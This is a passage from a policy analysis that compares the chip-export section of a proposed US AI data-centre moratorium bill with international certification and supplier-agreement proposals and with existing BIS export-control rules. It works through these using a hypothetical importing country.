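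Amodei's coalition begins with countries that already have access and largely agree with one another, and it becomes more attractive as it grows. Section 4, by contrast, would begin by cutting off every country that lacked the laws, including the allies whose cooperation any such coalition would need. A later section covers the evidence on whether either kind of pressure would get a law passed.

### Refusing to supply harmful uses

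Someone can also object to selling chips for a harmful purpose without believing that refusing will prevent the harm. A company may refuse to sell cameras to a secret police force because it doesn't want to take part, even if it knows a competitor will sell them. Backfill by competitors can ruin a policy against leakage, but it doesn't answer this objection.

If the aim is to avoid supplying repression or dangerous workplaces, the rule should depend on what the buyer will do with the chips. Section 4 would block sales to a German hospital group training a model to read scans if German law fell short, but allow sales to a company building a mass surveillance system in a country whose laws passed. This aim would be a reason for end-use controls, which the United States already has for other purposes. A test of national statutes makes sense only where the harm comes from the law itself, for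 example where a state requires its data centres to help it track dissidents.

When the bill was announced, Ocasio-Cortez's examples of harm were all from the United States: surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills. Yet the bill would let existing American data centres keep running while refusing chips to foreign ones for lacking protections that Americans also lack. This difference in treatment is easier to defend if the aim is to prevent new harm than if it is to refuse to take part in harm.

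### Objections to the moratorium and objections to the export ban

Most of the public argument has been about the domestic moratorium. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* reports that the environmental group Food & Water Watch called for a national moratorium in October 2025, and that other groups joined within months. Progressive Secretary's *Tell Congress to pass the "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act"* supports campaigns for the bill by Demand Progress and others, and argues that construction should wait until people know more about the data centres.

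The best-known objection is that a moratorium would help China. Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum called it a "surrender flag" and that Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed. Fetterman also wrote that "A moratorium is China First", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026). David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, has put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", though 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him in order to disagree.

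Several writers reply that China's AI progress depends on America's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American labs have shown to work, and sometimes obtain smuggled chips. If American labs held back each model for six more months, Chinese labs would wait longer for something to copy.

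ChinaTalk also notes that each improvement takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before. If each step took ten times as much, a lab that lost half its compute would fall back only about 0.3 of a step. The article concludes that limits on American compute would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. mtslive suggests that slowing American labs might be enough to slow everyone, though the author calls this speculation.

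These replies are good answers to the claim that any slowdown hands the lead to China, but they are weaker as a defence of the Moratorium Act, which has no end date. A 13-month lead can cover a six-month delay, but not a halt in construction that lasts for years while Chinese companies keep building. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect of safety rules on the race is "so small that even the sign is uncertain", but stopping all new AI data centres is a much larger intervention.

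The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objects that the moratorium would slow online services, raise costs and eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs. According to the coalition's figures, reported in WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*, American data centres supported 4.7 million jobs and generated $162 billion in tax revenue in 2023. Those totals come from existing data centres, which the moratorium would leave open, so they don't measure what the country would lose.

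None of these objections is about section 4. Some of the critics might like part of it, since it would stop the H200 sales to China that the administration allows. The sponsors could also use it to answer Burgum, arguing that other countries can't overtake the United States without American chips. The strength of that argument depends on how many chips China can make.

One objection to the export ban is that it would send customers to China. NDTV reports that Huawei bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government and that Washington scrambled to make a counteroffer. Section 4 would forbid such a counteroffer unless Egypt had the required laws. Someone who wants a moratorium at home because of electricity bills could reasonably oppose the export ban for this reason.

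Free-market critics could also argue that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic trade-offs well, a point associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek. Amodei mentions this point in his June essay, but thinks the risks are now clear enough to justify binding safety rules anyway. However, officials would have to judge far more under section 4 than in a safety test. Commerce staff who know about chips would have to decide whether, say, Korean law shares the wealth from AI widely enough. Even someone who accepts Amodei's case for testing models could doubt that these staff would make that decision well.

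### What advocates of a slower pace want done about chips

Support for slowing AI has grown since Sanders introduced the bill, but the new supporters don't necessarily want section 4. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". In the text quoted by Fortune (2026), they ask Washington to support international work on the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The request doesn't mention chip exports. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause, and the blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reads it as a request to prepare the means of slowing down later. A signatory could support chip controls as one of those means, or oppose them because they make agreement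 with China harder.

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of development, and that governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He also wants the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against smuggling and remote access, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. These controls apply to China because it is a rival, regardless of its labour or environmental laws, and Germany and Japan could still buy chips.

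His reasoning fits the race game better than section 4 does. The further behind China is, the less the United States loses by slowing down first. The Indian Express reports that he also thinks a wider lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and perhaps later add a mutual "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves.

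But China also has to want the agreement. Chen reports that the state-backed Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of using safety to hold back Chinese AI. The newspaper argued that shutting China out would make a loss of control over AI more likely.

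## Choosing a design: unilateral ban, certification or agreement

A government is easier to accuse of using safety as a pretext when it writes the standard, judges other countries against it and controls the chips. Under Section 4, the US government does all three. Since 2023, researchers have proposed several ways to divide these roles among governments and international bodies.

### Certifying countries

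*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses air travel as a model. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks countries against the same standards and can bar a failing country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related policies.

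An International AI Organization would certify countries based on how they regulate AI built outside military and intelligence services. Participating governments would agree on minimum standards and write them into their own laws, with some freedom over the form those laws take. The organization would examine each country's laws and its capacity to enforce them, then decide whether to certify the country. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips to those countries.

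A country that failed certification could still qualify by fixing the faults, with the organization's help. Similarly, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States gave training in Kyrgyzstan after an aviation audit of the country in 2016. A country too small to run its own AI inspectorate could ask the organization to monitor its companies, but its own government would impose any penalties.

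Trager and colleagues sketch a standard that would require licences for large models, for the firms that train them and for large data centres. Their example thresholds are 10^24 operations for a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre. At full rated speed, 1,000 H100s would perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days, so the data-centre threshold covers sites that could train such a model in a few weeks. A licensed data centre would have to account for every chip it bought and refuse to serve unlicensed AI firms.

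Governments often leave it to others to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because they lose trade by doing it themselves. The proposal includes an option to make enforcing the trade bans a condition of certification, so a government that stopped enforcing them would lose its own certificate. This would take more political will to launch, and the arrangement could collapse if a large market left. But Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players might be enough to start it.

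Certification would probably be necessary for chip imports but not sufficient, because Washington could still refuse a certified rival country on other grounds. The more often it did so, the less reason any country would have to seek certification.

### Agreements built around the chipmaking countries

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech on sharing nuclear technology, proposes an agreement between countries. Members would commit to regulating the most advanced AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stopping non-members from undermining either effort.

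Member countries would negotiate safety standards, a central organization would publish them, and each member would put them into national law. The organization's experts would inspect, members would review one another, and the most powerful members would use their own intelligence services and diplomats. A country that broke the terms would risk being expelled and losing access to advanced chips and AI software. O'Keefe would open membership to most countries willing to keep the terms, but gives no procedure for readmitting a country that the others have expelled.

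The benefits are meant to make the burdens worth accepting. A country might choose subsidised access to AI models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity for running them, or cash. O'Keefe worries that a country could collect the benefits and then leave with the hardware. Providing capacity in someone else's data centre reduces that risk because the host can switch it off, but the recipient may value it less for the same reason.

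*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty restricts its parties from exporting nuclear material to countries that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the proposed agreement, an international AI agency would develop safeguards and monitor compliance with them. The safeguards would build on national rules on security, data-centre reporting, risk assessment before large training runs and testing before release. Participating countries would refuse to sell large quantities of the best AI chips to a country that did not comply, but could reassess it if it later did.

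The agreement needs the active participation of only five suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It also covers very few chips, fewer than 1 in 400,000 according to an estimate in an earlier paper that Belfield co-wrote. Section 4's definition, by contrast, covers every chip and relies on the end use to narrow the ban.

Section 4 would withhold chips from the start, whereas Belfield would first set up a registry of chips, then records of who holds each one, then security features in the hardware, and only then withhold chips from countries that stay outside. He expects the institutions to take years or decades.

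Belfield expects resentment from countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many chips and had no effective regulation of advanced AI when he wrote. He also expects China to object, but argues that existing controls cut it off from advanced chips altogether, while his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. This argument is weaker now that BIS considers sales of the H200 to China case by case, as it has since January 2026, because China would now have something to lose.

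### Two designs that do not reward a country for its laws

Some proposals would control compute without making access depend on which laws a country has passed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" for dangerous training runs. International rules would limit how many chips factories make, who may buy them and how much computation anyone may use. Licences and export controls would block most violations in advance, regulators would seize chips or fine data centres afterwards, and auditors would check the records. The paper compares this to a tax system, with a tax code, deductions from wages and audits.

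It mentions limits of 10^20 operations a second for a cluster and 10^25 operations for a training run, figures common in such proposals. A cluster at the limit, roughly 100,000 H100s, could reach the training limit in about 28 hours at full speed. A cluster a tenth of that size would reach it in under two weeks, so limiting cluster size would not enforce the training limit unless somebody also tracked what the chips do.

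This design suits the aim of slowing a race better than the one in section 4, because the ceiling would also apply to Americans. It would not help a drafter who wants better foreign laws, since a country with excellent laws would face the same ceiling. An expert panel would revise the limit as better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes attaching the condition to the chip. Gomes advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, and Brazil would be among the countries subject to the condition. Chips would carry tamper-resistant parts that log large training runs and report at intervals, and manufacturers could then sell them more widely. Much of this hardware is not ready. Governments would negotiate the rules together, and regional authorities under bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur would check compliance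 and settle disputes.

A missed report would limit what the chip can do but not shut it down. Continued violations would lead first to compulsory repairs and closer monitoring, then to suspension of the certificate, and finally to referral to an international body that could prompt governments to impose export controls. To prevent abuse, several parties would have to approve any restriction, and the rules would expire unless renewed.

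Gomes argues that refusing access without offering a supervised alternative sends demand to smugglers, foreign cloud companies and suppliers outside Western rules. His evidence, including a smuggling ring that moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, shows that some buyers find another route, but not what share of them do. A government would need to know that share before giving up a ban.

### What labour and environmental terms would do to an agreement

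None of the five designs makes a country's labour or environmental law a condition of getting chips. Trager and colleagues list the broadest range of harms, from biased algorithms to threats to public safety, and they would consult unions while setting up the organization. O'Keefe comes closest to the Moratorium Act's aim of sharing the wealth from AI, but the commitment he proposes is between countries and doesn't cover how a government treats its own workers. He limits the binding standards to catastrophic risks and leaves models without dangerous capabilities to each country's own policy.

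No government has negotiated any of these proposals, so there is no direct evidence of how extra terms would affect them. But when an agreement needs every government's consent, extra terms can prevent it even if each government would probably accept them. Suppose all five chipmaking governments have to agree, and each has a 90% chance of accepting a safety standard. If they decide independently, the chance that all accept is 0.9^5, or 59%. If labour and environmental terms are added, and each government has an 80% chance of accepting those, the chance falls to (0.9 × 0.8)^5, or 19%. Real governments influence one another, so the true fall might be smaller.

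Governments also have less reason to insist on labour and environmental terms than on safety terms. The Netherlands has a selfish interest in whether Malaysia lets somebody train a model that can help make a pathogen, because the pathogen could reach Rotterdam, but Malaysian electricity bills don't affect the Dutch. Emissions do cross borders, so there is a stronger case for including a climate term in the agreement than one on union jobs or utility prices.

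An extra term can persuade countries to join an agreement if it benefits them, as O'Keefe's benefit-sharing is supposed to. A labour term might attract a government that fears losing work to cheaper, more automated competitors, and its unions might then support the agreement. But the same term would require those competitors to give up their advantage, and the Moratorium Act offers them nothing in return except chips they could buy before.

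A drafter who wants safety, labour and environmental conditions could put them in separate agreements. Trager and colleagues note that global standards can exist alongside stricter ones among aligned countries. The safety conditions could go in the global agreement and the labour conditions in the stricter one. The United States would have to meet the labour standard itself before it could plausibly ask other countries to join.

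### Conditions on countries or on buyers

Labour and environmental standards already apply to some traded goods, but usually companies, rather than countries, have to meet them. The Forest Stewardship Council, for example, sets a standard for responsibly produced wood. Environmental, social and business members have equal voting power in its assembly, and auditors check firms and their forests regardless of the country's laws.

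Data centres could be audited in much the same way. An auditor can check whether a site in Frankfurt pays the prevailing wage, receives a subsidy or won a local vote. Most of the Moratorium Act's data-centre requirements could therefore become conditions on the buyer, and an operator that met them would not have to wait for the German parliament to act. The Act's other two sets of requirements are harder to turn into conditions on a buyer, because a company can't create a government review of AI products or share out a whole industry's wealth.

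The case for judging countries rather than companies is strongest where the regulator needs access to secrets. To check how a company trains an advanced model, an inspector may have to see methods that would be valuable to its rivals. Certification leaves that inspection to the company's own government. Trager and colleagues warn that other governments would probably resent foreign inspections of their firms, and that requiring them on top of certification would make a country's certificate worth less.

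Judging individual buyers also does little to change their country's laws. If every careful German company can get chips, the German government is under no pressure to regulate the careless ones.

### All or nothing, or by degrees

Suppose a government values access to chips at 100 points, and would lose 20 points politically by passing a safety law, 30 by passing a data-centre law and 70 by passing a worker law. Under an all-or-nothing ban, it would lose 120 points to gain 100, so it would pass none of them. If each law earned a third of the access, it would pass the safety and data-centre laws but not the worker law.

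Now suppose the worker law costs only 40. The three laws then cost 90 in total, and the all-or-nothing ban gets them all passed. Graded access still gets only two passed, because the worker law costs 40 and brings in 33. A ban can get more laws passed than graded access but risks getting none, so the choice depends on how hard the most unpopular law is to pass. Section 4's worker requirement would be very hard to pass in many countries, which favours grading, at least for that requirement.

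A country that doesn't meet the conditions could still get some chips. Belfield's agreement restricts only large quantities, so small buyers there could keep buying. He also suggests that governments could sell chips with limited networking to countries that can't have normal chips. A buyer could use them one at a time but would struggle to join them into a cluster for training an advanced model.

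Grading countries doesn't help if they can't move between grades. The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into close allies with almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries that already couldn't buy the chips, and a large group in between (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A parliament in the middle group could not identify a particular law that would move its country into the first. Turkel, in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, reports that critics including the Semiconductor Industry Association thought the system unrealistic and unenforceable, and argues that export controls should constrain adversaries and leave allies alone. His objection would apply more strongly to section 4, which makes no exception for allies.

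### One government or all the suppliers

Washington can restrict finished chips on its own for now, but a group of suppliers would also cover Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines.

Existing export-control groups, such as those for missile and nuclear technology, have a "no undercut" policy meant to stop a buyer refused by one member from buying from another. A chip agreement could adopt the same rule. O'Keefe expects allies to want procedures that also restrain the stronger members from acting on their own. Washington would lose the freedom to change the terms whenever it liked, but a country considering changing its laws to get chips would have a reason to believe the offer will still stand in five years.

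A government acting alone can also bargain with one partner at a time. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends this approach for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with continued work on secure data centres and safeguards to keep the two countries from overtaking the United States in compute. Such deals can fit each partner closely, but they give other countries little idea of what they would have to do to get one.

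Congress could start with a unilateral ban and keep the other options open by letting the Secretary accept an international certificate in place of his own judgement once a suitable body exists. Under either approach, buyers could still turn to a supplier outside the scheme. O'Keefe concedes that if China builds an independent chip industry, his scheme will be much weaker unless China joins.

### Ruritania orders some chips

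Ruritania is an imaginary country of 30 million people that imports all its AI chips. Its law requires safety tests before anyone releases a large AI model, and a regulator with 12 staff enforces it. The law exempts the armed forces. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that such exemptions recur across the jurisdictions it covers. Towns vote on new data centres, but the government gives the builders cash grants. Ruritania has no law on jobs lost to AI. A Ruritanian cloud company wants 20,000 H100s, and a hospital wants to put one server with eight H100s in a commercial AI data centre.

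Under section 4, neither order can go ahead. Ruritania has no worker law, its safety law covers only large models, and its grants break the rule on subsidies. The military exemption might also count against it, since the bill's requirement has no such exception. If the government ends the grants and widens the safety law within a year, but its coalition partners block the worker law, Ruritania still can't import the chips. Both buyers can rent American chips in the meantime.

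**Under certification**, the missing worker law, the grants and the military exemption make no difference. Ruritania fails because 12 people can't check what its AI companies are doing. It asks the international organization to monitor them, gets its certificate and can import the chips unless the US objects for another reason. But it must also stop importing AI products from uncertified countries. If China is one of them and Ruritanian firms rely on Chinese AI, Ruritania might lose more by giving up those products than it gains from the chips.

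**Under a supplier agreement** like Belfield's, the hospital gets its server straight away because the order is small. The cloud company has to wait until Ruritania complies with the agency's safeguards, which could eventually include data centre inspections. The company can't avoid the delay by ordering through another member country, but it might be able to buy chips with limited networking while it waits. Ruritania can keep importing Chinese AI, and under O'Keefe's terms it could also ask for subsidised access to American models.

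The results change again if Ruritania's laws or its enforcement do.

| Ruritania's situation | Section 4 | Certification | Supplier agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent safety regulation, no worker law | No chips for large-scale AI | Eligible for chips | Eligible for chips |
| All the laws in the Moratorium Act, none enforced | Probably gets chips | No chips | Small orders only |
| Repeals its safety law after delivery | Loses future chips | Loses future chips and AI exports to members | Loses future large orders |

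In the second row, Ruritania could pass section 4's test with laws it does not enforce, because the bill requires only that they be in effect. An official might interpret "comparable" to include enforcement, but is not required to.

In the third case, Ruritania keeps the chips it has already imported whichever design is chosen, so losing access to new ones would take time to harm it. Certification would put pressure on Ruritania sooner if it sold AI products abroad, because its exporters would lose customers in every certified country.

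## Comparing it with the conditions the United States already sets

Under BIS's chip rules, Ruritania's laws on AI safety, jobs and data centres would make no difference to either order. Officials would want to know whether the chips might reach China, who owns the buyer, and who would use the chips over a network. A few of the existing conditions depend on what a foreign government does, but the conditions are meant to protect American national security and, increasingly, American supply and investment.

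### From China to 43 countries

American companies have typically needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). A year later BIS extended the requirement to 43 countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports. They included Egypt, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains that BIS had seen Chinese companies getting restricted technology through third countries. An Egyptian company therefore needed a licence because of Chinese companies' conduct, regardless of Egypt's own AI laws.

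A third round, in December 2024, mainly targeted China's ability to make its own chips. It put more than 140 companies and other organisations on the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* (2024). Some of its controls exempted companies headquartered in allied countries.

### Country tiers and caps

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer than any other chip rule to grading every country. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia celebrates dumping of Biden-era AI chip export rules*, the United States and 18 allies would have had full access, while more than 100 countries in the middle tier would each have faced a cap of about 50,000 H100-class chips. Buyers in those countries could have imported up to 1,700 chips a year without a licence, and these wouldn't have counted towards the cap.

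A middle-tier company could get more chips by becoming a validated end user, a buyer that BIS has vetted in advance. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) quotes the factors behind the system: the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of compute and the security requirements the recipient had agreed to. Those requirements were meant to keep chips and models away from thieves and smugglers, and had little to do with the safety part of the Moratorium Act.

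The Biden administration also offered to double a country's cap if its government signed an agreement aligning its export controls, technology security and clean-energy efforts with those of the United States. This is probably the closest an American chip rule has come to an environmental condition, though it would have rewarded a negotiated agreement rather than the adoption of a particular law. The caps never took effect, but the offer shows how officials could have raised a cap in return for policy commitments.

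The companies that sell and use the chips strongly opposed the rule. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions* quotes an Nvidia vice president calling it a "200+ page regulatory morass", and an Oracle executive called it extreme overreach. Nvidia also argued, according to Tom's Hardware, that controls on countries other than China would drive those countries to Huawei. Both companies stood to lose sales, but American allies also objected. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, BIS announced that it would drop the rule, calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and bad for American innovation.

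The complaint about bureaucracy would apply more strongly to section 4 of the Moratorium Act, because officials would have to study foreign labour law as well as chip security. The complaint about 200 pages does not apply, since section 4 is much shorter, but it is short only because it leaves so many questions open.

Dropping the rule took 18 months. While it remained in the regulations, officials followed an older version of the licence requirement. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes that in July 2026 BIS relied on the unrepealed worldwide requirement to keep controlling chips bound for the UAE, although it wasn't enforcing that requirement elsewhere. BIS rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026.

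A chip company can handle this sort of confusion by hiring lawyers. It would be a bigger problem for a parliament asked to pass an unpopular law in return for chips, because a new administration could withdraw the offer in four months, as this one did, without changing the text.

### Conditions on sales to China

The January 2026 rule for China has much more detailed conditions than section 4. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (how fast the chip moves data to and from its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of roughly 16,000, because it does arithmetic at about the same speed as the H100. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names AMD's MI325X as another example. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a new chip designed to fit just under the limits would not qualify.

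Several conditions protect American customers. The exporter has to certify that sales to China won't delay any American order, and that they won't use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The 50% cap on shipments has the same purpose. If Nvidia had delivered 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could send at most 300,000 to China and Macau.

If the Moratorium Act stopped anyone from building or upgrading an American AI data centre, American deliveries would fall. This cap on sales to China would then largely stop rising, even if China had passed every law on section 4's list.

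Other conditions concern security. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and limit who can rent its chips. The applicant must list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The laboratory that tests each shipment must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. The testing must take place in the United States, and the easier review covers only exports from there, so an H200 made in Taiwan would have to pass through the United States on its way to Shanghai. If the manufacturer wanted to ship it directly, BIS would review the application with a presumption of refusal.

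An exporter that meets all these conditions gets a case-by-case review, so BIS can still reject the application. But the exporter knows what to include, and most of the evidence is sales records, customer files and test results, which Nvidia and its buyer can produce without the Chinese government's help.

China can therefore buy an H200 without changing a law, while section 4 could block its sale to Germany because German law doesn't guarantee union jobs at data centres. That will seem perverse to people who see chip controls as a tool against rivals, but those who see them as a way to raise standards everywhere will find the January rule perverse, because it requires nothing of the country with the most power to affect how AI develops outside the United States. President Trump's view is closer to the first. Existing controls cover only the most advanced chips, and CBS News' *After Nvidia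 scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* quotes him as saying, "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing".

### Conditions on data centres

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could rent them in other countries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in November 2026, is meant to stop this. It uses the term "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order that Trump signed in September. BIS issued the rule days after Jensen Huang stepped down as head of Nvidia, and during a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company with sites in Malaysia. Megaspeed told NPR that its business is lawful.

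The rule's threshold is 12 million TPP of compute rented to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. In H100s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 chips

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule let a buyer import more than twice as much without a licence. By the same arithmetic, 1,700 H100s come to about 26.9 million TPP. But the older limit applied to what a company in a middle-tier country could buy in a year, whoever used it, while the new one applies only to what a data centre rents to the restricted companies.

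The Malaysian company from the first section has 1,000 H100s. If it rents 700 to Chinese firms, it provides about 11.1 million TPP and stays under the threshold. If it also rents 100 chips to a Chinese customer at a second site that shares work with the first, the total is about 12.7 million and it needs a licence. BIS adds up "linked data centers" so that operators can't avoid the rule by splitting chips between sites. Holland & Knight explain that the control also covers indirect access, such as compute rented to an Indonesian firm that trains models for a Chinese one.

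A licence might be needed even below 12 million TPP, because BIS says an older rule already requires one where a single restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's compute. On that reading, one Chinese firm renting 600 of the Malaysian company's 1,000 chips would require a licence, while ten firms renting 60 each would not. BIS says the older rule always meant this, and it advises companies that have broken it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call the agency's claims about earlier deals contestable.

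BIS expects exporters to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. Data centres that were already over the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Shipments already on their way could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. Section 4 has none of these provisions.

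The rule also makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks posts on a social network or products in an online shop. The new control doesn't apply if a data centre provides compute to Chinese companies only for this purpose and the exporter reports it to BIS. BIS exempts these systems because it believes they don't pose the same threat to national security. Under the Moratorium Act, a recommender system would need government approval before release, so the two approaches differ on which uses of AI to control as well as how to control them.

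### Conditions on what governments do

The November rule also added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the countries whose buyers need a licence for advanced chips, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. This part of the rule looks most like section 4 because it applies to whole countries, so a careful buyer in Kuala Lumpur needs a licence because of what other buyers in Malaysia might do.

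The licence requirement exempts buyers that are headquartered in the United States or have an American parent, provided the exporter sends BIS a monthly report on who received which chips. If Microsoft and a Malaysian company build identical data centres on the same street, only the Malaysian one needs a licence. Under section 4, both would pass or both would fail, because the buyer's ownership makes no difference.

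A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains how BIS reviews applications for most destinations, and the National Law Review describes the review for the five new countries.

| Where the chips are going | Is a licence needed? | How BIS reviews the application |
|---|---|---|
| Most allies, such as Japan and Germany | Generally not | No review |
| China and Macau, chips of the H200's class | Yes | Case by case |
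| Other sales to arms-embargoed countries | Yes | Presumes refusal |
| Other countries in the pre-2025 licensing groups | Yes | Presumes approval |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless all recipients are on an approved list | Presumes approval |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | Yes, unless the buyer has an American headquarters or parent | Case by case |

Malaysian buyers generally needed no licence until November, but they now face a stricter review than buyers in some countries that have needed licences since 2023.

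For the five countries, BIS considers the effect on American national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. The last two are tests of the government, and the effectiveness of its export controls depends partly on its laws. So the United States already judges some foreign laws when it decides whether to approve a chip sale. But it judges them on whether they stop chips from being diverted to China, which is the subject of the American rule itself.

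A government on the list can work out roughly what would help its case. Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. BIS could use such records to look for missing chips, so a disclosure law might well count in Malaysia's favour, while a law sharing AI profits with workers would not.

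The rule's summary lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, but it describes no procedure for removing them. BIS can amend its regulations and is taking comments on this one until 19 January 2027, so the five governments can at least ask to be removed. A better record would help their companies win individual licences in the meantime, but that is a weaker incentive than a promise of removal.

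Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" risk more than import restrictions and the Entity List. Commerce could also impose new licence requirements, move a country to a worse position in the American export-control system or temporarily forbid exports to particular companies. Import restrictions could hurt a country that buys few chips but sells a lot of furniture or palm oil to Americans, whereas Section 4 only allows computing hardware for large-scale AI to be withheld. The rule's summary doesn't define tolerating evasion, so a government that passed a strict law and caught some smugglers but missed others might still not know how Washington would judge it.

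### Conditions agreed by deal

The Trump administration planned to replace the AI Diffusion Rule's tiers with agreements between Washington and individual governments. In May 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the UAE might have to invest in the United States or cooperate more closely on diplomacy to get advanced chips. The UAE had already pledged to invest as much as $1.4 trillion over ten years.

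Some of the UAE's terms are now in the regulations. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the country out of two groups that face tighter controls and into one with easier terms. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) reports that BIS's reasons included the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for an American military operation. A country can improve its position in the American system, but the UAE did so by being useful to the United States.

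The UAE didn't get free access to AI chips, because only recipients on an approved list can get them without a licence. According to Covington, the list consists of the UAE government, eight American technology companies including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42. The Emirati companies' approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" before then. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), they could instead apply to stay on the list by the route open to other Emirati firms.

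Unlike section 4, that route sets out how decisions are made. A company asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce, with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, decides within 30 days and notifies the company within another five. They consider American national security and foreign policy, including the company's record of complying with export rules. A company on the list is still subject to the other controls, so it would still need a licence to receive chips on behalf of a Chinese firm.

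According to Mondaq, the approvals are subject to the UAE's renewed commitment to match its own AI projects with investment in American AI infrastructure. The Moratorium Act would make that commitment very hard to keep, because it would stop anyone from building the new AI data centres in which the UAE is supposed to invest. The UAE would also almost certainly fail section 4's test, which requires union jobs, because it doesn't permit trade unions.

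Investment is a practical condition because a government can promise it without a vote in parliament and the two sides can negotiate the amount. But when the first chips ship, a ten-year investment pledge is as hard to verify as the enforcement of a new law. If an investor falls behind, the United States can withhold later shipments, though by then the first chips will have been running for some time.

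American construction firms and shareholders gain from Emirati investment, whereas section 4's labour and environmental requirements would mostly benefit people in the recipient country. An American administration will find the investment condition easier to defend to its own voters, but harder to present as a principle that other countries ought to accept.

### Human rights, American buyers and Congress

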